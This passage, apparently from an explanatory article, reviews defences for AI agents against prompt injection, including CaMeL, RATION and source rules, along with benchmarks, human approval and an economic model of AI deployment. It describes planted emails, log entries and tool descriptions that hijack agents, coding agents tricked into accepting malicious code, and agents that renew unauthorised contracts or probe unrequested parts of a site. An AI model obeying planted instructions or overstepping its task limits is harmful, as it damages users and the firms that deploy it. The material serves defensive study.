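CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, which depend heavily on what the agent discovers along the way. The 0.2% in the same row is little evidence of security, because an agent that completes no tasks is also hard to hijack. *AgentDyn* (2026) describes the benchmark as a test of usefulness and its attacks as relatively weak against the latest models.

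Du and colleagues also switched on RATION's controls one group at a time. On AgentDyn, limits on single actions cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%, and adding limits on totals cut it to 9.1%. Limits on totals matter because a series of permitted actions can still cause harm. In one of their examples, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

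RATION did less well against attackers who adapted to it. On DTap's telecom tasks, an automated search raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to 15.7%, mainly by exploiting tool descriptions, which RATION treated as trustworthy. Adding a step that restored the original descriptions cut the rate to 1.2%. The typical activity levels came from other tasks in the same benchmarks, so a real host with more varied work might need looser limits.

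In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) write rules about where a value may come from. In one example, a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt, and an email the agent reads during checkout tells it to buy diet pills as well. A rule requires the product number to come from the user's order history, so the code blocks the pill purchase. It then explains the violation and points the agent to the order history.

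On AgentDyn, with the open model Qwen3 235B, the rules stopped almost every attack regardless of how the system responded to a violation, but the response affected how many tasks the agent completed. Ending the task at the first violation lowered task completion by 36.2 percentage points, and a vague warning lowered it by 10.5. A specific explanation raised it by 6.5 points, to 61%, because it helped the agent return to its original task.

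These tests used one well-known type of attack and no adaptive attacker. On AgentDyn, the planted instructions often sit in the same document as information the agent needs, so a defence can't separate the two by source alone. Summers and colleagues used a language model to look for instructions in such documents, which makes that part of the defence probabilistic.

All these benchmarks count successful attacks without measuring the loss from each one. A $200 theft counts as much as a $2,000 theft, so the results leave out the main benefit of a spending cap.

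### Slow adoption

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar reports that no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, has adopted CaMeL or the two-model design. Most such products offer a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses the agent can reach, but users often have to switch it on themselves.

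McKerchar recommends that companies assume an attacker will take over the model, and that they contain the damage with controls outside it. One option is to keep passwords in a separate program that makes a fixed set of calls for the agent. A hijacked agent then can't reveal the passwords because it never has them, but it can still misuse the calls.

Anthropic has meanwhile made auto mode, a probabilistic mitigation, the default in Claude Code for several paid plans, as Willison notes.

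### When useful work conflicts with the limits

McKerchar also argues that strict limits conflict with what people want, which is agents that read their data, understand outside information and act on it. Companies have abandoned trials of agents that were too restricted to be useful. Benchmarks can miss this problem because most leave out the context-dependent tasks that Wang and colleagues describe.

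Hosts can often narrow an element instead of removing it. The guesthouse assistant could read any website and still write freely to the user's existing contacts, as long as it asked before writing to anyone new. The RATION results suggest that much of the usefulness CaMeL lost came from its fixed plans rather than from deterministic limits in general. Some tasks will still need broad access to private data and unrestricted communication, and Meta recommends supervision for these.

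Rules can also be wrong, either letting attacks through or blocking safe actions. CaMeL's normal mode let attacks through because of a programming error, and Progent, a system that restricts tool calls, let through 22.2% of the attacks that imitated trusted data. Summers and colleagues found that the model Kimi K2.5 completed fewer AgentDojo tasks because some of their automatically generated rules forbade safe actions. OpenAI warns that employees may turn to less supervised tools if controls obstruct legitimate work.

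A faulty rule is usually easier to fix than a model's judgement, because engineers can find the line of code and test the correction. McKerchar suggests first running new rules in a mode that only records what they would have blocked, so that a company can find overly strict ones before they interrupt anyone. This mode will not reveal rules that are too loose. To find those, OpenAI advises companies to plant harmful instructions in otherwise useful documents and check what happens in the system the attacker would want to affect.

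Even a correct rule can permit a harmful action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that planted text might get an agent that is allowed to send email to leak sensitive data in a plausible message. OpenAI gives an example without an attacker, in which an invoice agent renews an expiring software subscription. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, but the company never authorised it to sign a new contract. A limit tied to the task would have blocked this, although someone has to anticipate what each task includes.

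Such limits work regardless of what caused the agent's behaviour. Du and colleagues also tested agents that encountered a missing web page, with no attacker involved. The agents did something unsafe, such as probing parts of the site the user had not mentioned, in 83.3% of runs without a defence and in none with RATION.

### What human approval adds

Meta's rule relies on human approval for the riskiest agents, but people are often poor judges of an agent's requests. In the test Willison discussed, paid developers let through most of the dangerous commands. As a layer of defense, they supplied 0.15 units of effort, compared with 2.21 for auto mode.

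McKerchar writes that people approve requests automatically if they get too many, and Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Users also often depend on the agent to explain the request. When Choi and colleagues tricked coding agents into accepting malicious code, the agents asked for confirmation first, but the reasoning they displayed relied on false information from the attacker, so the change looked safe.

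An automated reviewer may not help the user much either. In the AgentDojo tests, a model that checks an agent's actions referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person. It gave the right reason for only one of them, and the other explanations could have misled the person deciding.

Human approval therefore works best for rare and irreversible actions, as McKerchar recommends, while common and safe ones go through automatically. OpenAI adds that the request should show the proposed effect, the affected system and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For a payment, ordinary code could display the amount and the recipient's account number directly from the payment system, so the user doesn't have to trust the agent's description. McKerchar also suggests having the user approve on a separate device, with a code valid for only one transaction, so that a hijacked agent can't fake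 the approval.

Requiring a person to approve an agent's messages before they are sent doesn't protect against everything the agent does earlier. OpenAI points out that if the agent has already read a sensitive record, the reviewer can't undo that, and the record might leak by another route.

### When better AI leads to less use

Limits on damage can also determine how widely a company uses AI. The business scholar Sukwoong Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how broadly to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, *d*. The firm's profit is

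(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + *d*)] × λαθ − *d*.

Here θ is the AI's capability and μ is the firm's readiness to use it. The first two terms are the productivity gain minus coordination costs, which rise with deployment. The fraction α/(α + *d*) is the probability of a breach, and λαθ is the damage from one, where λ measures how severe breaches are for this firm.

The damage depends on capability, θ, only because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74% of organisations said they gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but acknowledges that such surveys don't show access growing with capability.

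If λθ is greater than 1, the firm's best security spending is α(√(λθ) − 1), which brings the probability of a breach down to 1/√(λθ). Putting these values into the profit formula gives the best level of deployment:

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

A small increase in capability changes this level by 1 − √(λ/θ) per unit, which is negative when θ is less than λ. The firm then deploys less as AI improves, because the cost of security and breaches rises faster than productivity. If λθ is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing on security and deploys μ + θ(1 − λ). This amount also falls as capability rises if λ is above 1.

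The table shows the best level of deployment when μ is 2. The two values of λ, which Choi based on average breach costs in healthcare and retail, indicate only relative severity. The last column shows the same model's results for a firm that keeps the AI's access at the level given to a system with a capability of 1.

| Capability, θ | Severe breaches (λ = 2), access grows | Milder breaches (λ = 0.71), access grows | Severe breaches (λ = 2), access stays fixed |
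|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 2.29 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.62 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 3.08 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 3.63 | 4.17 |

Keeping access from growing with capability removes the paradox, and so does reducing λ to 1 or less, for example by storing data in separate systems so that a breach of one doesn't expose the others. Spending more to lower the probability of a breach would not remove it, because the firm has already chosen its best security spending in every cell. If access keeps growing with capability and λ stays above 1, deployment starts to rise again only once θ exceeds λ.

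A firm may also refuse an upgrade, which Choi calls the "sandboxing trap". When λ is 1.25, upgrading a system's capability from 0.5 to 2 lowers the firm's profit from 1.76 to 1.69, even though improvements beyond 2 would increase deployment. Such a firm may still be using more AI than is good for society, because customers and partners bear part of the loss from a breach. If their loss equals the firm's own, the socially best deployment is the one the firm would choose with λ doubled.

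The attacker in Choi's model doesn't respond to the firm's choices. In practice, limiting the damage often reduces what an attacker can gain, so the model may understate the benefit of containment. The model also assumes that a firm can restrict access without losing any productivity, which the results for CaMeL contradict.

CaMeL's strict mode completed 42% as many tasks as the undefended agent. By a rough calculation, if fixed access reduced the productivity gain from capability in the same proportion, the firm with λ = 2 and θ = 2 would deploy 1.02 instead of 2.17, hardly more than the 1.00 it chose when access grew with capability. In RATION's worst result, on AgentDyn, the agent completed 93% as many tasks as it did without a defence. By the same calculation, the firm would deploy 2.03 with a loss of that size.
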